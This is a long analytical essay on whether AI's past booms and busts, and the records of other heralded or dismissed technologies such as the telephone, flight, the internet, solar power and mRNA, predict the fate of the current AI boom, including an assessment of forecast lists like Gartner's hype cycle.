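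Virtual reality has lasted in training because practising on the real thing can be dangerous or expensive. Air forces use headsets to train pilots, and Walmart bought 17,000 in 2018 to train shop staff. Counterpoint Research reports that demand from businesses and governments is holding up in 2026, partly because they care less about price than consumers do.

Some of the best evidence for VR training comes from surgery. In a trial published in 2002, Neal Seymour and colleagues at Yale randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to ordinary training with or without extra practice on a VR simulator. In real operations, those who had used the simulator separated the gallbladder from the liver 29% faster and made about one-sixth as many errors. The trial was small, and its simulator had no headset. Trainees held real instrument handles and watched an ordinary monitor, much as surgeons do in keyhole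 operations.

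## What do AI's own booms and busts predict?

Sceptics often treat AI's own history of unmet promises as the closest precedent for the present boom. Historians usually count two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Sceptics infer that a field that has boomed and failed twice will probably fail again.

### What the pioneers predicted

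The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and some of its founders expected fast progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines clever enough to improve their own design would set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

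In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many such predictions to their original sources. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, they quote Simon's 1960 remark that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. Writers also quote Minsky as telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky said the magazine had made up his prediction.

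A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed than its famous quotations, which were more optimistic. In the survey, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The field was still too optimistic, because nearly three in five respondents expected human-level AI by 2022.

### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

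Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program with a 250-word vocabulary that translated a few dozen preselected Russian sentences. US agencies then paid for a decade of research, and in 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to review it.

ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had produced a usable machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect". It cited a test in which people given machine-translated physics papers read 21% more slowly, and with 29% lower comprehension, than people given human translations. Having a person correct the output reduced these gaps to 11% and 13%, but the Georgetown team found that this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

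The samples the committee printed show the cause. The programs replaced words using a dictionary and some grammar, without knowledge of the subject. One printed "earth/land/soil" and left the reader to choose. Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets".

ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed the technology, since the US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators seeking work and no requests for a full-time one. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, though a few projects carried on and several others had stopped before it came out. He thinks the government had spent closer to $12–13 million than the usually quoted $20 million.

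Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work in AI, for his opinion of the field. He spent two months on it. His survey, reprinted with replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), divides AI into the automation of particular tasks, computer models of the nervous system, and work on robots that was meant to connect the two. He saw respectable progress in the first two areas, though less than researchers had promised, and thought the third had disappointed most.

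Lighthill blamed much of the trouble on the "combinatorial explosion". Many programs of the time solved problems by trying sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a three-step problem has a thousand possible sequences and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. A program could therefore do well in a demonstration with a few toy blocks but be useless in a real factory.

British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the government continued to support it at only two universities. Lighthill's opinion was not purely technical. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that Lighthill had always believed the best research was tied to practical problems, and that the Council had steered his supposedly independent report.

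American funding for neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, also largely disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. But Muehlhauser notes that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because money for practical applications made up for the cuts to basic research. Historians disagree about whether the first winter affected the whole field.

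### Expert systems

The second boom was built on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. An engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote the answers as rules of the form "if this is true, do that", and the program applied the rules that fitted each case. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called R1 to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont used 100 such systems, which together saved about $10 million a year.

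The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain started programmes in response.

Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain. R1's rules described the parts DEC sold, and those parts kept changing. By 1987 R1 had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers expected to change about half of them every year. Any new rule could also interact with old ones in ways nobody had planned.

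The programs also failed abruptly outside their specialty. In 1984 the AI pioneer John McCarthy described how MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, would treat a patient with cholera. It would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before then because MYCIN had no rules for keeping patients alive during treatment.

Sales of Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a journal exchange, cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline from July 1990 about "Big Cutbacks" in the American industry. Japan closed the Fifth Generation project in 1992, after spending about $400 million without building the intelligent computers it had planned.

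Researchers anticipated the second winter and introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, when Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that expectations were too high. Muehlhauser argues that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly for narrow commercial programs. He knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. The second winter is therefore good evidence about how companies oversell software, but weak evidence about predictions of human-level AI.

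### Watson Health and self-driving cars

Two later disappointments each affected a single product, while the rest of the field kept growing. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM said Watson would help doctors next. But quiz questions have short, agreed answers. Medical records are full of gaps and abbreviations, and specialists often disagree about treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" advice from its cancer product, which IBM had trained largely on invented cases. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of what it had built, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

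Developers of self-driving cars repeatedly missed the dates they predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors planned to start a robotaxi service in 2019, but abandoned the project in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

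Rare events were the main obstacle for self-driving cars. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so handling ordinary traffic for thousands of miles is little evidence that a car is safe.

Driverless cars eventually arrived. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025, mostly in China. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

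Robotaxis are still rare compared with services like Uber, which handles more than 200 million trips a week. The World Economic Forum's survey forecast for 2025 would have required about 28 million driverless cars in the United States, and Waymo had about 3,000. Driverless taxis missed every promised date, but they did eventually work.

### Studies of old forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, and reduced each one to a single date. The dates often differed by fifty years, and about a third of them were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save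 them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong recalculated the share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. It was 54% for researchers working on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

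A weaker form of the clustering therefore remains, though the data are thin. Muehlhauser points out that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only five forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded from this research that anyone using a forecast of AI's arrival should be much less certain of its date, though people often cite the research as a reason to expect AI later than forecasters say. A date that carries little information could be too early or too late. Levermore (2023) checked AI researchers' predictions from a 2016 survey and found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

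### How much two winters can show

Suppose a forecaster starts with no opinion about how often AI booms fail, treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives the probability that the next boom will fail after *n* failures in *n* booms:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Based on two past failures, the present boom has a 75% chance of failing. If Nilsson is right that the 1970s were not a general bust, there was only one failure and the chance is 67%. Counting a third failure would make it 80%. The chance of success is therefore between 20% and 33%, higher than the 10% used earlier as an illustration. With two failures, the odds of success start at 1 to 3. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the boom will succeed as if it will fail would raise those odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of success.

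Even this calculation gives the record too much weight, because the formula assumes the booms are alike. They happened in one field and involved some of the same people and institutions, so the second was not an independent test. Any technology that succeeds after several attempts also has a run of failures first. Neural networks fell out of favour after 1969, revived in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s. A sceptic in 2011 could have cited both failures, but in 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems descend from that approach. Machine translation had a similar history. ALPAC was right about its immediate prospects, and Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in it was "almost shameful", but by 2016 Google was translating more than 100 billion words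 a day.

The table compares the two failed booms with the present one.

| | 1956–1973 | 1980s | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main method** | Searching through possible steps, with hand-written grammars for language | Rules taken from interviews with specialists | Neural networks that learn from vast amounts of data |
| **Computing** | Shared machines running about a million instructions a second | Lisp machines, then ordinary workstations | Many thousands of chips, each doing about a quadrillion simple calculations a second |
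| **Who paid** | Mostly governments | Companies and governments | Consumers, companies and investors |
| **Main obstacle** | Methods that worked only on small problems | Upkeep of rules and failure outside one specialism | Errors, cost and slow adoption by companies |

A method's newness is weak evidence by itself, because expert systems were also new in 1980. It matters more whether the new method removes what stopped the old one. Learning from data removes the need to interview specialists and write thousands of rules by hand, which made expert systems expensive. It also gives a program some knowledge of subjects its developers never thought about, which MYCIN lacked.

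A lack of computing power had held neural networks back. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which groups of parts work together and no single part has an easily described job. Two years later he noted that simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells at most, and he expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took tens of millions of times as much computation as training the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

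Paying customers are a weaker safeguard against a bust than AI's defenders suggest. Companies spent billions on AI in the 1980s, and DEC saved money with it, yet the industry still shrank. Today's customers include many millions of consumers as well as companies, so losing one kind of buyer would be less likely to end the boom. But Watson failed because of the gap between a good demonstration and a dependable product, and that gap remains. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. It expects companies to cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks.

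The best sceptic of the first boom, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, relied on this kind of reasoning about methods. In 1965, with no earlier AI winter to draw on, he argued that the programs of the day lacked abilities that people use without following explicit rules. Muehlhauser expected the critique to be poor, but judged it largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

### The slump predicted for 2024 and 2025

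Several analysts thought generative AI was about to repeat the old pattern. Gartner publishes a "hype cycle", a curve on which expectations of a technology peak, collapse into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and partly recover. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed generative AI past its peak and predicted that other AI techniques would produce more value that year. A year later, Gartner placed generative AI in the trough (BigDATAwire, 2025) and AI agents at the peak (Gartner, 2025).

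In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (September 2025), the economist Servaas Storm went much further, declaring that the world had reached "peak GenAI", that building larger models would bring rapidly diminishing returns, and that a speculative bubble was about to burst. He called OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, a dud that could not label Oregon correctly on a map, and wrote that language models still could not play chess reliably. He also cited Apple research in which models failed a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi even when given the method for solving it. Storm accepted that specialised AI was useful in some fields.

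*Understanding the LLM Bubble*, a February 2026 essay in American Affairs, agreed with him. It argued that two years of ChatGPT upgrades had brought users no major new benefits, and that the boom would "inevitably collapse" without huge productivity gains.

No slump had come by December 2026, and the claim that the models had peaked was wrong. Even Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who still doubted that investors would earn a return, acknowledged in June how far the technology had advanced. ChatGPT's weekly users had tripled since early 2025. The bubble Storm thought was about to burst had lasted another fourteen months, and the largest technology companies planned to spend more on data centres in 2026 than in 2025.

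Storm mistakenly treated the errors of 2025's models as permanent limits of their design. Besides building larger models, developers trained models to work through problems in steps, rewarded them for answers that a computer could check, and let them run code and use other software. Lighthill and ALPAC had also judged a technology by its current failures, but the methods they examined improved little for years, while developers found ways to improve language models within months.

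Gartner's forecast is harder to score, because its curve tracks expectations and a technology can improve while its buyers are disappointed. Companies struggled to profit from generative AI, and in October 2026 Gartner still described the value they got from AI as uneven. But anyone who took "past the peak" to mean that the technology would decline would have been badly misled. Digital Today reports that on Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI, coding assistants were already climbing out of the trough, although none of the 30 technologies on it had reached the final stage of proven, stable use. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, Gartner expected assistants such as ChatGPT to reach that stage soon.

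## Which technologies were dismissed and then transformed society?

Defenders of a new technology often answer a list of flops with a list of technologies that experts dismissed but that then spread widely. *A brief history of tech skepticism*, an article in the management magazine strategy+business, quotes fourteen dismissals, from an 1825 attack on the steam locomotive to a columnist's doubt in 2006 that Apple would ever sell a phone. The article gives no sources, and several famous quotations of this kind are garbled or invented. The best-documented cases are more useful because they include the sceptics' reasons.

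### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell's first working telephone, in March 1876, carried sound in only one direction, so nobody could hold a conversation on it, according to *A Web Around the World, Part 5* (2022). His backer and future father-in-law, Gardiner Hubbard, reportedly offered the patent that year to Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls Western Union's refusal the worst decision in American business history. The only source for the price is a 1915 recollection by Bell's assistant, according to Wondermark's *True Stuff*.

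The railway lawyer Chauncey Depew left a fuller account. Hubbard offered him a sixth of the business for $10,000, and Depew asked Western Union's president, William Orton, for advice. Depew recalled that Orton called the telephone a toy and said Western Union held an earlier patent that made Bell's worthless. Orton had a conflict of interest, since Hubbard had campaigned against Western Union in Congress and the courts. Western Union later bought rival patents, hired Thomas Edison to design a better telephone and competed with Bell, so it can't have thought the invention useless.

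Investors had doubts too. In mid-1879 Bell's company sold shares with a face value of $100 for about $50 each. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, say investors could reasonably have worried about the technology, the demand for it or the competition. Western Union then settled its legal dispute with Bell and left the telephone business, and within months the last of the shares sold for $600. The telephone took much longer to change daily life. About a third of American households had one in 1920, and the share didn't pass half until after the Second World War.

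### Powered flight

In October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, crashed into the Potomac River. On 9 October, *The New York Times* called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". The editorial writer reasoned that birds had taken thousands of years to evolve flight, so engineers might need one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial, as IFLScience points out.

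Two weeks after that editorial, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that an aircraft could not land safely, because it would drop like a dead weight once it stopped. But pilots land by gliding down and stopping on the ground, as the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had done in some 2,000 glides in the 1890s.

Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, describes how doubts about the airplane outlasted the Wright brothers' first flight. In 1904 and 1905 the brothers flew over a pasture beside a railway and a public road near Dayton, Ohio, and by October 1905 they had covered 24 miles in one flight, but local newspapers printed almost nothing. "We just didn't believe it," one city editor told Kelly. Reporters had come to watch in 1904, but the engine misfired and the machine flew only about sixty feet. The Wrights convinced the public in 1908, when Wilbur flew before crowds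 in France. By the late 1950s more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea.

### The internet

The scientist Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker (Poynter, 2015) when *Newsweek* published his column "The Internet? Bah!" on 27 February 1995. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and said no online database would replace a daily newspaper (reprinted in The Hustle, *Newsweek in 1995*). Amazon began selling books online that July.

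Stoll based his predictions on the internet he already knew. In *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions*, WJC (2018) notes that Stoll's 1995 book on the subject contains little about the World Wide Web, which easy-to-use browsers were just making popular. Stoll later called the column a "howler", but Houston Press credits him with spotting a lasting problem, the mass of unedited information that readers have to sort for themselves.

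The economist Paul Krugman made a more instructive mistake, because he argued from past hype. *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998) revisits *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count, only about a third had happened. He concluded that technology was disappointing people, and predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have "nothing to say to each other". He also predicted that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. About two-thirds of American adults were online by 2005.

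Krugman's base rate was reasonable, but he applied it to the wrong class. He himself noted that the predictions that came true were mainly about information processing. A forecaster who had used only predictions about information processing would have given the internet better odds than one in three.

BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of Krugman's forecast. The defense has some merit, since American productivity grew quickly from the mid-1990s to about 2004 and then slowed for years. But Krugman also predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998, and Econlib (2010) reports that it did not. He told Snopes that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

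### Solar power and messenger RNA

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The Economist's *What makes solar energy revolutionary is the rate of growth* (2024) reports that the world reached that figure in 2016. Even the campaign group Greenpeace projected only 921 gigawatts. According to TaiyangNews' *Ember*, the total was about 2,900 gigawatts by the end of 2025, nearly twelve times the IEA's projection. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, writing in pv magazine, reviewed the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that it had projected total energy demand well but largely underestimated solar.

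Jonathan Koomey examined how the IEA projected solar growth in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. In its main scenario, the IEA kept government policy roughly constant and projected that the world would install about the same amount of solar each year. But the cost of panels had fallen by 20–25% each time total production doubled, so even flat yearly sales would have made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels attract buyers without new subsidies. Growing from 23 gigawatts in 2009 to 2,900 gigawatts takes seven doublings, which at that rate cuts the cost by about 80–87%.

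The agency has a partial defence. IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* attributes much of the growth to governments that kept raising their targets. In 2008 China's target for 2020 was 1.8 gigawatts, and by 2016 it was 105 gigawatts. A projection that assumes constant policy does not forecast such changes. Still, Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* cites researcher Auke Hoekstra's finding that the projections had been too low every year since 2002, which was reason enough to change the method.

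Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins, so doctors could in principle inject it to make a patient's body produce its own medicine. Katalin Karikó worked on this at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Funders rejected her applications, and the university demoted her in 1995. The doubters had good reasons, because the molecule breaks down quickly and injected RNA caused inflammation. In 2005 Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of its building blocks prevented most of the immune reaction. Regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines, against Covid-19, in December 2020.

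### Quotations that don't hold up

IBM's Thomas Watson supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Fred Shapiro, editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, found no record of the line before 1981. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro gives IBM's explanation that people garbled remarks Thomas Watson Jr. made to shareholders in 1953. IBM had shown plans for one model to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and received 18. Shapiro also calls Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody "undoubtedly apocryphal".

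The supposed internal Western Union memo calling the idea of the telephone "idiotic" is a fabrication. Wondermark found no trace of it before 1968, when an engineer published a version he had assembled from two copies circulating in Boston. People often say the memo was addressed to Depew as president of Western Union, a post he never held.

The physicist Lord Kelvin probably never said that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Today in Science History reports no known authentic source for the quotation, though MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, presents it as genuine. MacTutor also quotes an 1896 letter in which Kelvin said he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any air travel except ballooning, so the quotation exaggerates his view only slightly. Ken Olsen, the founder of DEC, did say in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home, but he later explained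 that he had meant a central computer that ran the house.

The invented versions make the sceptics look more foolish than they were. Orton actually argued that Western Union could beat Bell with its own patents, a serious argument that the company went on to test.

### What the sceptics had in common

Several critics treated an early version of a technology as the final one. Stoll did this with the internet before the web, and Karikó's doubters did it with unmodified RNA. The IEA's projections left out falling costs. The *Times* was right about Langley's aircraft but wrong about flight in general. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that the aircraft barely flew even after another designer rebuilt it years later.

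However, sceptics who turned out to be right also judged technologies by their early versions. Critics of the Virtual Boy judged home VR by an early headset, and the ALPAC committee judged machine translation by its first programs. So if a sceptic judges a technology by an early version, that is not much evidence that the sceptic is wrong.

As with past busts, it is more useful to ask whether the obstacle was already shrinking. Lilienthal had answered Newcomb's point about landing with his glides before Newcomb made it, and the IEA could have seen that solar panel prices were falling. But this test would have failed for messenger RNA, because in 1995 little suggested that the inflammation problem would soon be solved.

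### The same standard for this list

Of these successes, only the telephone and the internet clearly changed how most people live, the test that nuclear power failed earlier. Solar panels now generate roughly as much electricity as nuclear plants and have better prospects. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar met three-quarters of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. But a household on solar power lives much like any other. Only about one person in ten flies in a given year. Messenger RNA vaccines reached billions of people, but whether they changed how people live depends on how much credit they get for ending the pandemic.

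Anyone who compiles such a list picks cases by how they turned out, as Eden did with his flops. These lists leave out correct dismissals, though most dismissed inventions stayed dismissed. Kelly records a neighbour of the Wrights saying that people would fly when they discovered perpetual motion. The neighbour was wrong about flight, but inventors have proposed perpetual motion machines for centuries and none has worked. The magazine strategy+business used its list to argue against writing off the metaverse, which has so far disappointed.

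### Why a forecaster needs all four cells

Sorting technologies by what people said about them and what happened gives four groups:

| | Transformed society | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Heralded** | Internet | Segway, molecular nanotechnology |
| **Dismissed** | Telephone | Perpetual motion machines |

Sceptics of AI cite technologies that were heralded and then failed, while its promoters cite ones that were dismissed and then succeeded. To learn whether heralding predicts success, failure or neither, a forecaster has to compare the share of heralded technologies that succeeded with the share of dismissed ones that did, which requires counting the successes and failures in both groups.

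Kahn's book listed 100 innovations that he thought very likely and 25 that he thought less likely. Krugman found in his column that none of the 25 had happened.

| Kahn's rating in 1967 | Happened by 1998 | Had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | About 33 | About 67 |
| **Less likely** | 0 | 25 |

Kahn was confident about 100 of the 125 innovations, and all 33 that succeeded were among those 100. The success rate was therefore 33% for the innovations he was confident about and 26% for all of them, so his confidence was a mildly good sign even though two-thirds of his confident predictions failed. Looking only at the 67 failures would make it seem a bad sign, while looking only at the successes would make it seem more reliable than it was.

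These figures are rough. Krugman relied on his own judgement and was arguing that progress had disappointed. An innovation can also happen without transforming anything, and a rating of "less likely" is much milder than a dismissal. With only 25 cases, a record of no successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 11%. The count also depends on when it was made, since Krugman's example of a failure was the housecleaning robot, and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002.

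Some technologies have also been both heralded and doubted. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* reports that the US government's energy forecasters were too optimistic about solar in 1979 and 1990 and too pessimistic from 2000. Sceptics list nuclear power as overhyped because of Strauss's 1954 speech, while strategy+business lists it as vindicated because of a doubt it attributes to Albert Einstein in 1932. AI has drawn both reactions since the 1960s, when Simon heralded it and Dreyfus doubted it. A fair count therefore has to start from a list written before the outcomes were known, such as Kahn's.

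## How often do heralded technologies transform society?

Researchers have scored several lists of promising technologies that, like Kahn's, were written before the outcomes were known. The reported success rates range from about 1% to about 80%, mainly because the researchers defined success differently. Some asked whether a technology came into existence, some whether it sold well, and one whether it changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

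### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner has published its hype cycle for emerging technologies since 1995. The chart plots expectations against time, and every technology on it sits somewhere on the same curve. Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

1. **Innovation Trigger:** a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof that it works as hoped.
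3. **Trough of Disillusionment:** the excitement wears off as early users report problems.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment:** users learn what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of Productivity:** mainstream organisations adopt it.

The shape of Gartner's hype cycle implies that technologies will recover after they disappoint. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, however, an analyst says that some technologies fall into the trough and never come out.

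Anyone can test the hype cycle by following each technology from one year's chart to the next. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a review that did this in 2016, found nothing useful and wrote his own. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the opening, which covers the 1995 chart. Object-oriented programming, one of the entries, is now so common that programmers hardly notice it, while "emergent computing" has disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

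Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on Gartner's hype cycle charts and found that only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve roughly as Gartner drew it. More than fifty appeared for only one year. About a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for several years became obsolete before they had any mainstream success.

The Economist extended this work in August 2024. It found that about a fifth of technologies complete the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same technologies, and recovering from the trough means completing the cycle, then about 20% of all technologies fall into the trough and recover, 30% fall in and do not recover, and the other half never fall into it. The Economist also noted that many technologies spread widely without any crash.

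In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the hype cycle curve in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers could study peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that every technology goes through all three. Gerard points out that smartphones were already on the Slope of Enlightenment in the 2006 chart, apparently without ever having been at the peak.

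For a forecaster, the main problem with The Economist's "fifth" is that a technology can reach the plateau without changing society. The Gartner analyst's examples of technologies that have reached it or are about to include knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts that are useful to companies but that most people have never heard of. The figure also leaves out technologies that succeeded without a crash, so it doesn't measure the share of technologies that people adopted or the share that changed society.

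### Lists of breakthrough technologies

*Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a list of ten breakthrough technologies in 2001 and has published one every year since 2003. Its editors consult experts and choose technologies they expect will soon have "a profound impact" on the economy, work and daily life. This criterion is close to the definition of a heralded technology used so far.

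Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, scored the 40 choices from 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 by their worldwide sales, mostly in 2015.

| Sales | Number of technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10–100 billion | 3 | Biometrics, distributed storage, power grid control |
| $1–10 billion | 8 | Natural language processing, synthetic biology |
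| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 | Brain–machine interfaces, personal genomics |
| Less than $100 million | 14 | Nano solar cells, injectable tissue engineering |
| Too vague to score | 7 | Universal translation, Bayesian machine learning |

Four of the 40 technologies passed $10 billion, which is 10% of the full list and 12% of the 33 that Funk could score. At one point in his discussion, Funk gives the figure as one in 40, but his tables list four.

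Some of his choices favoured the magazine. When a definition was uncertain, he used the larger market or left the technology out. He searched for sales under broader terms, using "big data" for data mining and "smart grids" for power grid control. Sales of $10 billion are also a modest test of profound impact, since smart grids passed it and few households live differently because of them.

The date of scoring lowered the magazine's score. Two of the ten technologies from 2001 had passed $10 billion in sales by about 2015, while none of those from 2005 had reached $1 billion. Funk considered whether he had judged too early and decided that he had not. He argued that people use forecasts to choose what to fund and study, and that a forecast that needs more than ten or fifteen years to come true is of little use to most of them. But a technology that takes longer can still transform society.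 Natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, was on the 2001 list and had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk checked. By spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products work with language, had combined revenue running at more than $50 billion a year. Counting natural language processing as a success raises the score to five in 33, or 15%.

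Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never listed. The largest were smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and the internet of things (everyday objects with network connections) at $130 billion. The magazine therefore missed important technologies, but we can't tell from his list how often unlisted technologies succeed, because Funk looked only for successful ones. Other people had heralded some of the eight, including tablets, which Bill Gates predicted in 2001 would be the most popular kind of personal computer in America within five years.

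Funk blames the magazine's choice of experts. University researchers think technologies grow out of scientific advances, so they nominated what sound like research fields, such as glycomics (the study of sugars in living things) and metabolomics (the study of the small molecules that cells produce). The technologies that sold well mostly depended on electronic parts and internet connections that were already getting better and cheaper every year. Fingerprint readers, for example, became practical once processors were fast enough to analyse the prints.

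The list supports him. About ten of the 33 scorable technologies are mainly software, data or networks, and all four that passed $10 billion are among those ten. Four in ten is far better than the rate of about one in eight for the whole list, though ten cases are few and it is easier to sort them neatly once the results are known.

In Issues in Science and Technology in 2019, Funk recommended judging a new technology by similar earlier ones. He compared AI to big data and said the comparison suggested pessimism, even though he had found two years earlier that big data was the most successful of the magazine's 40 choices.

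His figures for big data also show how unreliable market sizes can be. In 2017 he put its sales above $100 billion, mostly using 2015 data. Vinsel and Funk put the market for "big data/algorithms" at $46 billion in their 2022 essay. They also put virtual reality at $16 billion and augmented reality at $11 billion, while IDC counted about $12 billion for the two together in 2020. Market-research firms draw market boundaries differently, so a technology near a threshold can pass or fail depending on which report a researcher uses.

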